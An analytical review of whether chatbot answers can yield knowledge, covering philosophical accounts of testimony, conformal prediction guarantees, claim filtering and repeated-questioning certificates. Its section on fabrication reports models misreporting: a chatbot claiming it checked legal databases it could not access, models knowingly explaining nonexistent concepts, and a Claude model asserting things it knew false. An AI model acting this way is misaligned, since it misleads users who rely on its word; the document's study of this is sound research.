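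It is also unclear how likely an error must be before it could "easily" happen. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Its correct diagnoses are safe in a hospital that almost never sees SARS, but not in one where SARS is common. He suggests that a possibility counts as close if its probability is above some threshold. This would make safety measurable, but if only probability mattered, a one-in-10-million lottery win would be a remote possibility and the ticket-holder would know that she had lost. Pritchard needs another measure of closeness, and he does not say how to apply one to a chatbot's answers. Chatbots sometimes fabricate answers, but this shows only that they are not perfectly reliable.

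### Fabrication and indifference to truth

Pritchard tries to fill this gap by explaining why chatbots fabricate. A human expert who says something false is usually confused or lying. He argues that fabricated answers, often called hallucinations, instead reveal what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", meaning that the system has no concern for whether its output is true. As evidence, he says that a chatbot usually retracts a false answer as soon as the user challenges it, whereas we would expect a liar to stand by the story.

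He cites no measurements of how often this happens, and there are exceptions. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* (2025) recounts a 2023 case in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had supplied were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. Retraction would also show indifference only if chatbots gave up true answers as readily as false ones. A chatbot that withdrew its errors but stood by its correct answers would be responding to the truth, even if it did so late.

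Some measurements from 2026 bear on the question less directly. *PhantomBench (2026)* tested language models, including small and older ones, on concepts that do not exist. The models treated a concept as real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether it existed. In many cases, then, they could apparently recognise that a concept was not real but explained it anyway. Anthropic similarly found a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also found that another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, went along more often than other recent Claude models with instructions to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged them fairly harmless.

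These findings support Pritchard's claim that accuracy does not always determine the answer. But they count against the stronger claim that language models have nothing to do with truth, since a model that represents an answer as uncertain or false must have some internal state that bears on whether the answer is true. Models also differ in how often they hedge when they fabricate. *Refusing the Impossible (2026)* tested 17 models on programming tasks that included theoretical impossibilities and tools that do not exist. The two oldest models hedged in 4% of their fabrications, compared with 29% for the three models that fabricated least. The overall correlation was moderate and fell just short of statistical significance. Still, a warning gives the user a reason to doubt that particular answer, even if the model goes on to fabricate it.

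Current error rates depend heavily on the model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with 79% correct and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. When it gave a full answer, it was right about 87% of the time. On an earlier and easier set of questions, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% correct and a net score of 43, which implies that it answered 24% incorrectly.

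The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, not the chance that an answer is false. For Fable 5.2 it is roughly 57%, or 12 out of 21. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%, so when they did not give the correct answer, they nearly always declined or gave a partial one. They answered at most 4% of all the questions incorrectly. If such a model got, hypothetically, half the questions right, about 96% of its full answers would be correct.

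An 87% success rate on these questions would not justify a pharmacist in acting on an unchecked dose. But Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become easy for models, so the figure understates their accuracy on everyday facts. The results for Gemini 4 also show that frequent fabrication is not inherent in generative AI. A system that seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one does much of what Pritchard would expect from a source that cared about accuracy.

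A source can be safe without caring about truth. A thermometer's readings, for example, can be safe because a physical process connects them to the temperature. A chatbot's answers likewise need something that connects them to the facts. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes two such connections. A model trained only on text inherits the effects of corrections that people made in the past. If it can also search records or run code, new evidence can correct the answer it is giving now. A plausible citation generated from patterns in text may be right, but the way the model produced it gives little reason to think so. Pritchard's argument is strongest for obscure facts that a model recalls from training, and much weaker for an assistant that reads the current product information before it answers.

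### Errors in image classifiers

Nikolaj Pedersen reached a conclusion similar to Pritchard's in a talk at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), arguing that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge because they are unsafe. His evidence came from adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel them. One method alters a single pixel. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly but would have mislabelled one that looks identical, its success can seem lucky.

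Vandenburgh had already replied to this kind of argument. Two nearly identical images can come from very different situations. Adversarial images usually exist because someone set out to fool the classifier, so they are a remote possibility where nobody is likely to try. Human vision has the same weakness. A zoo could fool visitors by painting mules to look like zebras, but this does not stop people in ordinary zoos from knowing they are looking at zebras.

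Whether someone knows a thing can depend on their surroundings. In an example of Alvin Goldman's, a driver passes through an area full of fake barns and happens to look at a real one. She does not know that it is a barn, because she could easily have been looking at a fake. Pedersen's argument is therefore strongest where attacks are likely, as with systems that look for fake accounts on social media. It gives much less reason to doubt an AI's reading of a scan in a hospital that keeps outsiders away from its images.

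### Does knowledge need a speaker?

Pritchard also argues, independently of error rates, that trusting a person's word involves expecting her to tell you what she believes, and that generative AI has no beliefs. He illustrates this with Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe it.

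The pupils in the example seem to learn about evolution from a speaker who does not believe what she says. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that learning from others requires the speaker to believe it. Iizuka (2024) explains in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that Lackey requires a speaker's statements to be reliable but does not require the speaker to know that they are true. This seems to allow for learning from AI. However, Freiman (2024) notes in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Lackey restricts her account of testimony, the philosophers' term for learning from what others say, to persons, who have intentions and motives.

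Other philosophers require someone who can answer for the claim. Sanford Goldberg argues that we must be able to assess a testifier as rational and responsible, and that when a computer gives false information we blame the programmer or our own use of it. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that travellers can keep their grounds for believing an announcement after learning that the voice is automated.

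Fricker's concession seems right. Responsibility gives speakers a reason to be careful, which makes their statements more reliable, but testing and correction can make a machine reliable too. A machine cannot owe the pharmacist an explanation if the dose is wrong, which matters a great deal for redress but much less for whether she knows the dose.

Freiman's solution is to keep the human concept of testimony unchanged and add a new one. In earlier work, he and Boaz Miller used the term "quasi-testimony" for machine statements. He now proposes "AI-testimony", which has three conditions: the output makes a claim, no other person is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and it seems to the recipient like something a human would say. These conditions define a kind of output but don't settle when to believe it, since an invented dose and a correct one can both meet them. In *The Turk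 Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new concepts of this sort help much and recommends reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while remembering that they are not.

Another option is to treat the AI as an instrument. Iizuka takes from Sosa the view that a belief based on an instrument is justified if the instrument is in fact reliable in the situation and the user has some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as past results or what others have told her. Freiman and Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate. Iizuka replies that people who look at a clock normally believe only that it is *about* five to two, and a small error does not make that false. The reply works for measurements but not for everything a chatbot produces, since a citation that is only approximately right may not lead to any document.

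Edward Mark's talk at the UC Irvine conference treats a language model as a reporter of what some authority would say, so there is again a responsible speaker behind the output. A user is justified in believing the output if the authority has made the claim, the model reliably reports it, and the user has good reason to think that it does. The pharmacist could then treat "1000 mg" as a report of the regulator's limit. A fabricated source clearly fails the first condition, because nobody made the claim.

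### How users judge a chatbot's word

Even if knowledge from a chatbot is possible, users may be badly placed to tell which answers to believe. Magnus considers five ways in which people judge unfamiliar sources and argues that chatbots frustrate them all to some extent:

- **Authority.** A chatbot has no expertise or concern for truth of its own.
- **Style.** People who write like physicists usually know some physics, but a chatbot can imitate the style without the knowledge.
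- **Plausibility.** An absurd claim is a reason for doubt, but a plausible one is weak support, since a chatbot does not mark the difference between asserting and guessing.
- **Testing it on familiar facts.** ChatGPT answered Magnus well on a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, then badly on a closely related but obscure thesis.
- **Comparing sources.** Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots adds little, and that consulting traditional sources makes the chatbot unnecessary.

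Magnus tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and some of these points are out of date. Models now hedge or decline to answer more often, and a chatbot that finds the right page in a long document saves work even if the user then reads the page. The point about style still holds, because better models write more fluently whether or not they are right.

Iizuka is more hopeful, and uses a simple model to show how a user's judgement can make up for an unreliable source. Suppose a chatbot's statements are true with probability *a*, and the user correctly judges whether a statement is true with probability *b*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement she accepts is true is *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). If *a* is 60% and *b* is 90%, this probability is about 93%.

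The model assumes that users are as good at rejecting falsehoods as at accepting truths. Fluent fabrications make that doubtful. If a user still accepts 90% of true statements but rejects only 30% of false ones, the proportion of true statements among those she accepts falls to about 66%, hardly better than the chatbot alone. Iizuka agrees that only experiments can establish how good people's judgement is.

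### Trustworthiness without beliefs

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that an AI system can be trustworthy without having beliefs or goodwill. In their view, it is trustworthy if its disposition to do what its function requires is strong enough for the context. Some functions come from the designer's intentions. Others come from history. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because doing so explains why hearts still exist.

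When these functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the one that comes from the system's history. They imagine a cancer-detection system designed so that it cannot recognise simple tumours. It works as designed but is less trustworthy than a normal system, since such systems stay in use because they detect tumours.

The account is harder to apply to general chatbots, which people use for many purposes. A fabricated dose is a malfunction if chatbots remain in use because they give correct answers, but this is less clear if they remain in use partly because their answers are pleasant or persuasive. A specialised dosing assistant avoids this problem, since it has little use apart from giving correct doses. But an assistant with a strong disposition to answer correctly can still fail occasionally, so even if it is trustworthy, its present answer may be wrong.

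Simion and Kelp also use a system's function to decide whether it has to be explainable. Someone who is refused a mortgage needs to know why in order to improve her credit score, so a credit-scoring system should be able to explain its decisions. They think a diagnostic system can be trustworthy without explaining much to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. That reasoning does not apply to the doctor or pharmacist, who may be able to use an explanation to spot a mistake.

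## Can statistics guarantee a single answer?

Statisticians can attach a proven error rate to the outputs of almost any predictive model, even one that nobody understands. Their method, conformal prediction, replaces a single answer with a set or range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. But that probability is an average over many cases, and a theorem limits how far anyone can guarantee it for each case.

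### How conformal prediction works

Laboratories usually estimate a patient's GFR from a blood test, because measuring it directly takes much longer. Suppose a program makes these estimates, and a hospital has also measured the GFR of 99 patients directly. The hospital wants to report a range around each new estimate that will contain the true GFR 90% of the time. It could use split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method:

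1. Developers train the program on data from other patients.
2. For each of the 99 patients, the hospital calculates the gap between the program's estimate and the measured GFR. These patients are the calibration cases.
3. It adds one to the number of calibration cases and multiplies the result by 90%, which gives 90.
4. It sorts the gaps by size and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. Suppose this is 6.
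5. For each new patient, it reports the program's estimate plus or minus 6.

If the GFR of 38 is an estimate of this kind, the range for the pharmacist's patient is 32 to 44. The metformin limit is 1000 mg throughout that range. With a threshold of 8, the range would be 30 to 46, and the pharmacist would have to allow for a limit of either 1000 mg or 2000 mg.

The proof assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which the cases arrive does not affect their probability. The new patient's gap is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 gaps, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The proof does not require the program to be accurate. An inaccurate program has larger gaps, so its ranges are wider, but they contain the truth just as often.

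The general statement uses *X* for the features of a case, *Y* for the right answer, *C*(*X*) for the set or range, and α for the error rate that the user allows. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, define marginal coverage as

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α, whatever the distribution of the data.

The probability here is an average over both new cases and possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage a hospital actually gets varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around a mean of 90%.

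A small sample also rules out very low error rates. For an error rate below 1%, the hospital would need the 100th smallest of 99 gaps, which does not exist, so the range would have to include every possible value. An error rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration cases, and no number of cases is enough for an error rate of zero. Conformal prediction therefore cannot guarantee in advance that every output will be correct, unless each output is a list of all possible answers.

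For multiple-choice questions, developers can replace the gap with one minus the probability that the model assigns to the right option. The set then contains every option whose probability is high enough. The 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, so a user who sees a set with only one option can't assume that this answer has a 90% guarantee. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 questions get a single option and 400 get several. If all 400 longer sets contain the right answer and 500 of the 600 single answers are right, coverage is 90%, but only 83% of the single answers are right.

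### What the average hides

Average coverage can also hide a group of cases with a high error rate, which is another instance of the reference class problem. Suppose a system covers the right answer for 98% of 900 easy questions and 68% of 100 hard ones. It succeeds on 882 + 68 = 950 of the 1,000 questions, so it meets a 95% target although it fails on almost a third of the hard ones.

Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but never right for patients under 25. To exclude this, the ranges would need conditional coverage:

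P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*) | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every *x* and whatever the distribution of the data.

The doctor's statement would then have at least a 95% chance of being true for each patient, given that patient's age, history and symptoms.

Conditional coverage is an even stricter demand for factual questions. Two patients with the same features can respond differently to a drug, but the maximum dose of metformin for a GFR of 38 is the same every time someone asks. Once the calibration sample and the model's output are fixed, the prediction set either contains that dose or does not. Conditional coverage of 95% would mean that the set contained the correct dose for that question in at least 95% of possible draws of the calibration sample and model output.

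### Why no method can cover every case

Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that conditional coverage is impossible in any useful form without assumptions about the data. As Barber and colleagues restate the theorem, a method that achieves it without such assumptions must produce ranges of infinite expected length at almost every feature value that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

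Data about other cases cannot rule out something unusual about this one. Suppose a method predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 points, and suppose there is a second population, identical to the first except that people with almost exactly this patient's features see a fall of 80 points. If such people are rare enough, the past data will almost certainly include none of them. The method will then produce the same range for both populations, and in the second it will be wrong for this patient nearly every time. To have conditional coverage in every possible population, the method would have to include 80 in its range and, by the same argument, every other number.

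The theorem concerns the *expected* length because a method can meet the condition by tossing a weighted coin, giving the range "any number at all" 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise. This covers the truth for 95% of patients of every kind but gives the doctor no information. By the same reasoning, the set for a multiple-choice question would have to include every option, right or wrong, at least 95% of the time.

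Abrupt changes like the one in the second population occur in medicine. The metformin limit doubles between a GFR of 44 and 45, and a method with data only from patients on one side of that threshold could not predict the change.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker condition, in which coverage must reach 95% in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. One way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. That allows at most 5 errors in 1,000 cases, so even if all 5 fall in one group of 100, the group's error rate is 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this if the guarantee must hold for all such groups and all distributions.

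They reject the solution because its ranges will generally be extremely wide. The width depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% range is only about 43% wider than a 95% range, which many users could accept. For groups that make up 1% of the population, the target becomes 99.95%, and the range is about 78% wider than the 95% range. This increase in width grows without limit as the groups shrink towards a single person, and it can be much larger if the model occasionally makes very large errors.

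### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to cases that recur exactly. If the only feature is a whole-number GFR, a hospital can calibrate separately for each value. It needs at least 9 calibration cases with a given value to get a finite range at 90% coverage, and at least 19 at 95%.

Any question to a chatbot can recur, because it is a string of text, but most long questions are so rare that no calibration sample contains even one copy. The guarantee is then as uninformative as it would be under the theorem. When a factual question does recur often, checking its answer once against a good source is better than calibrating on the question, because the answer stays the same.

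Statisticians can also assume that the data are smooth, meaning that similar cases have similar outcomes. Conditional coverage then approaches the target as the sample grows. However, *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) points out that such assumptions are usually hard to verify and become less useful as the number of features increases.

The most practical option is to choose the groups in advance. A hospital could calibrate separately for men under 25, men aged 25 to 35 and so on, to get 95% coverage in each group. This would solve the problem in the 1,000-question example if someone could identify the hard questions beforehand. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, note that each group still needs enough cases for its ranges to be informative.

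Groups of similar patients are harder to cover if a group can be centred on any point in the space of features. Barber and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on the number of features relative to the number of cases. Useful ranges are possible with few features and many cases, but programs that compare questions by meaning often describe each one with hundreds of numbers. With 384 numbers per question and fewer than about 190 past cases, no method that works for all exchangeable data can improve on simply raising the overall target.

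Lee and Ren propose a different compromise, which can limit how often the error rate is very high. Its main form controls the root mean square of the error rates in different neighbourhoods of the data, so a large local failure counts for more than several small ones. If the ordinary average of the local error rates is 10%, up to 20% of cases could be in neighbourhoods where the error rate is 50%. If the root mean square is 10%, at most 4% could be. The pharmacist would have a better reason for confidence, but she still could not tell whether her question was among the 4%.

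### Filtering the claims in a chatbot's answer

A paragraph from a chatbot has no natural range around it. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to such answers in 2024 by deleting doubtful claims, an approach known as conformal factuality. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

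1. A program splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim an uncertainty score.
2. For a set of calibration answers, people or another model label every claim as true or false.
3. For each of these answers, the developers find the lowest uncertainty score among the false claims. Any cut-off below that score would leave only true claims.
4. They choose a cut-off that is low enough for the required share of calibration answers. With 99 answers and a 10% error rate, it is the 10th smallest of the scores from step 3.
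5. In each new answer, the program deletes every claim whose score is above the cut-off.

Suppose the assistant tells the pharmacist that the limit is 1000 mg (uncertainty score 0.2) and that metformin is unsafe for anyone with kidney disease (score 0.7). A cut-off of 0.4 would keep the correct claim and remove the false one. By the earlier ranking argument, at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claim.

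Conformal factuality gives a stronger guarantee than a limit on the share of false claims. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that describe images, limits the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. At a 10% limit, every answer with ten claims could contain a false one. Conformal factuality at the same level allows at most 10% of answers to contain any false claims. A pharmacist who needs every statement to be right should want the stronger guarantee.

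The main drawback of filtering is that it also removes true claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues filtered long answers from small open models at an 80% target. For Google's Gemma-3 12B, the standard method removed about 81% of the correct claims and left fewer than five claims per answer. Judging by the result for random scoring, only about 14% of Gemma's claims were false to begin with. The filter had to remove so many correct claims because its uncertainty scores separated true claims from false ones poorly. On a scale where random scoring got 0.14 and perfect separation would get 1, the best scoring method reached 0.24.

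An answer with no claims left also counts as a success. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filters on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, giving the models reference texts. At high targets, many filtered answers were empty or useless. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and whether they still contain enough to answer the question.

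Filtering is harder still when one claim depends on another. In a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, "*p*² is even" makes sense only if the reader still has the earlier step "*p*² = 2*q*²". *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) uses a method that keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps that support it. With hand-made scores, the method removed up to 60% of true claims at strict error rates. When the scoring was trained to retain more true claims, the method kept up to 141% more on competition mathematics at the same level of reliability.

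Better scores can therefore recover much of the lost content. Another approach samples complete answers from regions where the model's claims score well, instead of deleting content. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports that this produces more useful answers than filtering at the same target, especially when the claims depend heavily on one another.

All these guarantees are only as reliable as the labels on the calibration claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to label theirs, so their method controls the rate of claims that GPT-4o would mark as false. If GPT-4o labels a common misconception as true, the filter can keep it without raising the measured error rate.

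### Guarantees that depend on the prompt

A single cut-off for all questions tends to be too strict for easy ones and too lenient for hard ones. In 2026, two groups tried to adjust the cut-off to each prompt.

Rubashevskii and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a suitable cut-off from a numerical summary of the prompt's meaning. They used its predictions to rescale the uncertainty scores, then calibrated the rescaled scores on separate data. Their tests covered eight categories of question, including films, cities and works of art.

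In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) generated several answers to each prompt and kept those that a second model, the verifier, scored well enough, aiming to keep at least one correct answer. The cut-off depends on features of the prompt, such as how poorly its sampled answers score on average, which is a sign of difficulty.

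The table compares the lowest coverage in any group under a single cut-off and under one that varies with the prompt.

| Experiment | Target | Worst group, single cut-off | Worst group, varying cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubashevskii and colleagues, Gemma-3 12B | 80% | 65% | 78% |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 80% | 73% | 79% |
| Ye and colleagues, school mathematics | 95% | 80% | 88% |
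| Ye and colleagues, trivia | 70% | 49% | 63% |
| Ye and colleagues, simulated data | 90% | 57% | 89% |

The varying cut-off helped in every experiment, but Rubashevskii and colleagues' theorem guarantees only average coverage, which is weaker than the table may suggest. The improvement within categories depends on how well the neural network predicts the cut-off, and nothing guarantees that it will predict well for a new kind of question. Their method also removed about as many claims overall as the standard method did.

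Ye and colleagues prove a form of conditional coverage that holds for weighted averages over prompts, where the weights come from a family of functions that the developers choose in advance. For school mathematics, these were quadratic functions of the difficulty measure. The experiment's five difficulty groups do not correspond to such functions, so coverage in the hardest group could fall to 88% without contradicting the theorem. A second version of the method allows for an unlucky calibration sample. It also assumes that the scores vary smoothly, and its guarantee is still an average over prompts. This version raised coverage in the worst trivia group to 69%.

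On school mathematics, a simpler method did almost as well: keeping only the answer the verifier scored highest gave a correct result 96% of the time overall and 87% of the time in the worst group. The varying cut-off reached 88% in that group but kept more than two answers per question on average. The simpler method would be better here for a user who wants one answer, because it doesn't leave her to choose between conflicting ones.

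### When use differs from calibration

Conformal guarantees fail when the calibration cases are not exchangeable with users' cases. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by calibrating on one school or university subject and testing on another. It covered 16 open models and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With a 90% target, every model fell well short on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half of the pairs.

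Lin and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble those in the new subject. This raised median coverage for every model and made the sets only modestly larger. But the method needs a batch of questions from the new subject, and its guarantee is 90% minus an amount that depends on how differently the model's scores behave there. Nobody can measure that amount without correct answers from the new subject.

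Chen and colleagues found similar failures in conformal factuality. When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and filtered answers from another model, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, and the drop was significant in mathematics. In a harsher test, they replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty. Few ordinary users will face so many planted errors, but an assistant that reads unreliable web pages might.

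Even with the same model and the same questions, a change of settings can break the guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied two settings on eight small models: temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On a hard multiple-choice test with a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% when the settings in use matched those at calibration. When they did not match, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%.

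Lowering the temperature can remove an option from the set even though the model has no new information about the question. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the set includes every option above 20%. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 84% and 16%, so the second option drops out.

A hospital that runs its own model can avoid this failure by recalibrating whenever it changes a setting. Doula and Mühlhäuser also describe a cautious alternative: calibrating under each setting that might be used and applying the most lenient threshold, which makes the sets larger. The pharmacist who uses a commercial chatbot has neither option if the provider can change the settings without telling her.

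### Calibration for each individual

Some systems give a probability forecast instead of a set. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, but this too can hold on average without holding for each individual. For example, a model may predict a median income for each person that is too low for every man and too high for every woman. If there are equal numbers of men and women, half of all incomes can still fall below the predicted medians, so the model is calibrated on average even though every prediction is wrong.

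Zhao and colleagues define individual calibration as calibration for each combination of features separately. They prove that if every combination has zero probability of recurring, no finite amount of data can verify individual calibration for a forecaster that always gives the same forecast for the same features. For any test that such a forecaster sometimes passes, there is another population in which it passes at least as often even though its forecasts are badly wrong for almost everyone.

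Checking a probability for an individual is difficult because each person supplies only one outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives everyone a 50% chance of recovering. In one population, each patient does have a 50% chance. In another, half the patients are certain to recover and half are certain not to, with no visible pattern in who does. A sample with one outcome per patient looks the same in both populations, so it cannot show whether the forecaster is right about each individual.

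Zhao and colleagues found that forecasters can achieve a weaker kind of individual calibration by adding randomness. The forecast for any one person then varies from run to run, so that its median is too high about half the time and too low the other half. Developers can verify a sufficient condition for this with a finite sample. However, the randomness makes the forecasts less precise, and averaging several forecasts to remove it also removes the guarantee.

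Individual calibration is useful against people who exploit systematic errors. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a bank whose credit forecasts are calibrated on average gives at most 25% of its approvals to unqualified customers, as long as applicants are typical of the population. But if the only applicants are people whose credit the bank overestimates, all its approvals could be mistakes. With individual calibration, the 25% limit holds whoever applies. In simulations, the randomised forecaster earned the bank more when customers applied strategically and less when they applied at random.

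The bank benefits because it makes many decisions, and errors in opposite directions cannot all favour the same customers. A patient who receives a single forecast gains much less. She knows that the forecaster has no consistent bias against people like her, but her own forecast may still be far too high or too low, partly because it depends on a random number.

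## Do repeated questions and stated confidence show which answers to rely on?

Statistical guarantees require past cases with known right answers, and many questions people ask AI have none. Even where a right answer exists, the user usually doesn't know it when she has to decide. She can still ask the question again, perhaps in different words, and see whether the answer changes. She can also ask the model how confident it is.

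### The reliance certificate

Vardi and Sedoc turn repeated questioning into a procedure for grading a single recommendation. They apply it to choices between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and define four categories of warrant:

- **No warrant:** the recommendation lacks support even in the situation as described.
- **Conditional warrant:** it has support there, but not in some reasonable, more specific version of the situation.
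- **Basic warrant:** it has support in every reasonable, more specific version, but not in some broader or related situation.
- **Strong warrant:** it has support in all of these.

Nobody can observe warrant in this sense directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from the model's behaviour and call the result a reliance certificate. Suppose a model recommends the laptop. The tests come in four tiers:

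1. **Repetition.** Software asks the same question ten more times, with a setting that lets the model's answers vary.
2. **Equivalent wording.** It swaps the order of the options, asks which is worse instead of better, does both at once, or replaces a word with a close synonym. The model should still favour the laptop.
3. **Narrower contexts.** It asks about eight more specific groups, such as engineering students or art students.
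4. **Wider contexts.** It asks about eight broader or related groups, such as students in general or high-school pupils.

One reversal is enough to fail a tier. If the model switches to the tablet when the order of the options is swapped, the recommendation gets no warrant. If it switches only for art students, the recommendation gets conditional warrant, and the buyer learns that she should find out what her students study, which she could not learn from a confidence figure alone. If it switches only for high-school pupils, the laptop keeps basic warrant, which is enough for someone buying for a college.

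Ten repeats are a fairly weak test, because a model that picks the other option 10% of the time will still give the same answer all ten times in about 35% of cases.

### How well the certificate worked

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 questions covering 22 topics, and the results depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got "no warrant" for 81 of its recommendations, while GPT-5.6 Sol got "no warrant" for 25 and "strong warrant" for 36.

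To test the categories, Vardi and Sedoc put the same questions to 63 people, with 20 to 22 answering each one. They expected people to agree more often when a recommendation has support however they interpret the question. Higher categories went with more human agreement for all seven models. The relationship was significant for six, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. The equivalent-wording tests contributed most to it. The wider contexts added no significant information for any single model, although few recommendations got to the stage where that tier could make a difference.

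However, human agreement is a doubtful standard, because people can disagree about a question when they don't know the answer. Participants split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, although the evidence points strongly to coal.

A second test avoided this problem. Vardi and Sedoc used 40 more questions, ten in each of four categories. Subject experts had set or reviewed each question's category in advance. For all six models, the average grade never fell from one expert category to the next, and the upward trend was significant for five. The certificate matched the experts' category for 30% of questions with GPT-4.1 nano and 60% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving every question the same category would have matched 25%.

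Even with the best model, the certificate's category differed from the experts' on four questions in ten. The certificate is therefore informative, but this level of agreement is a weak basis for relying on any one grade. More encouragingly, when experts had named a preferred option for a question, every model that passed the first two tiers on it had recommended that option.

### Does a stable answer have support?

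Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "support" and "reasonable" undefined. They point out that philosophers do the same with related ideas, such as safety, which requires a belief to stay true in "nearby" situations that nobody has precisely defined. Their main restriction is that testers must decide whether a variation is reasonable without considering whether the recommendation survives it.

This leaves much open, because almost any recommendation fails under some more specific description. A laptop is the wrong purchase for students who already own one. If that variation is reasonable, the laptop recommendation can never have more than conditional warrant. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, wrote the variations, so in practice whatever Haiku produced counted as reasonable. Certificates built from a different model's variations also correlated with human agreement.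 But the buyer cannot tell from a correlation across 100 questions whether her own recommendation would have kept its category under that model's variations.

A model can also be stable without a good basis for its answer. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could receive strong warrant for everything, and suggest screening models on varied questions to find those that always get the same grade. Screening would catch a model that is stubborn on every question, but it could miss one with a fixed bias on a single topic, such as a preference for job applicants from famous universities. Screening also judges the model by its performance on other questions, so the case for believing a certificate rests partly on a track record, which the certificate was supposed to supplement.

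Conversely, a recommendation can have good support even if the model's answer varies. All the participants thought that hotels in a resort area are usually nicer than hotels near an airport, but Llama 3.1 8B's answer got "no warrant", so it must have changed when the question was repeated or reworded with the same meaning. This is a reason not to rely on Llama's answer alone, but it doesn't justify booking the airport hotel. Passing the tests makes it unlikely that an answer was an accident of wording or chance, but doesn't rule out a mistake that the model makes every time.

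In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure stability inside the model instead. They train a classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then check how often a statement treated as true keeps that status when combined with others the model does not reject. "Oslo is in Norway" would be less stable in a model that also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The study tested 12 models on three subjects. In 30 of the 36 combinations, less stable statements shifted more when users challenged them, even after matching for how strongly the model favoured each statement. The measure predicts which answers a model is likely to give up under pressure, but a false statement could also score as highly stable.

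### When every answer agrees

For questions with known answers, researchers can measure how well agreement between a model's answers predicts that they are correct. The best-known method of using agreement is self-consistency, in which a model answers a question several times and the user takes the most common answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) traces the method to Wang and colleagues and reports their premise that different lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer while errors vary.

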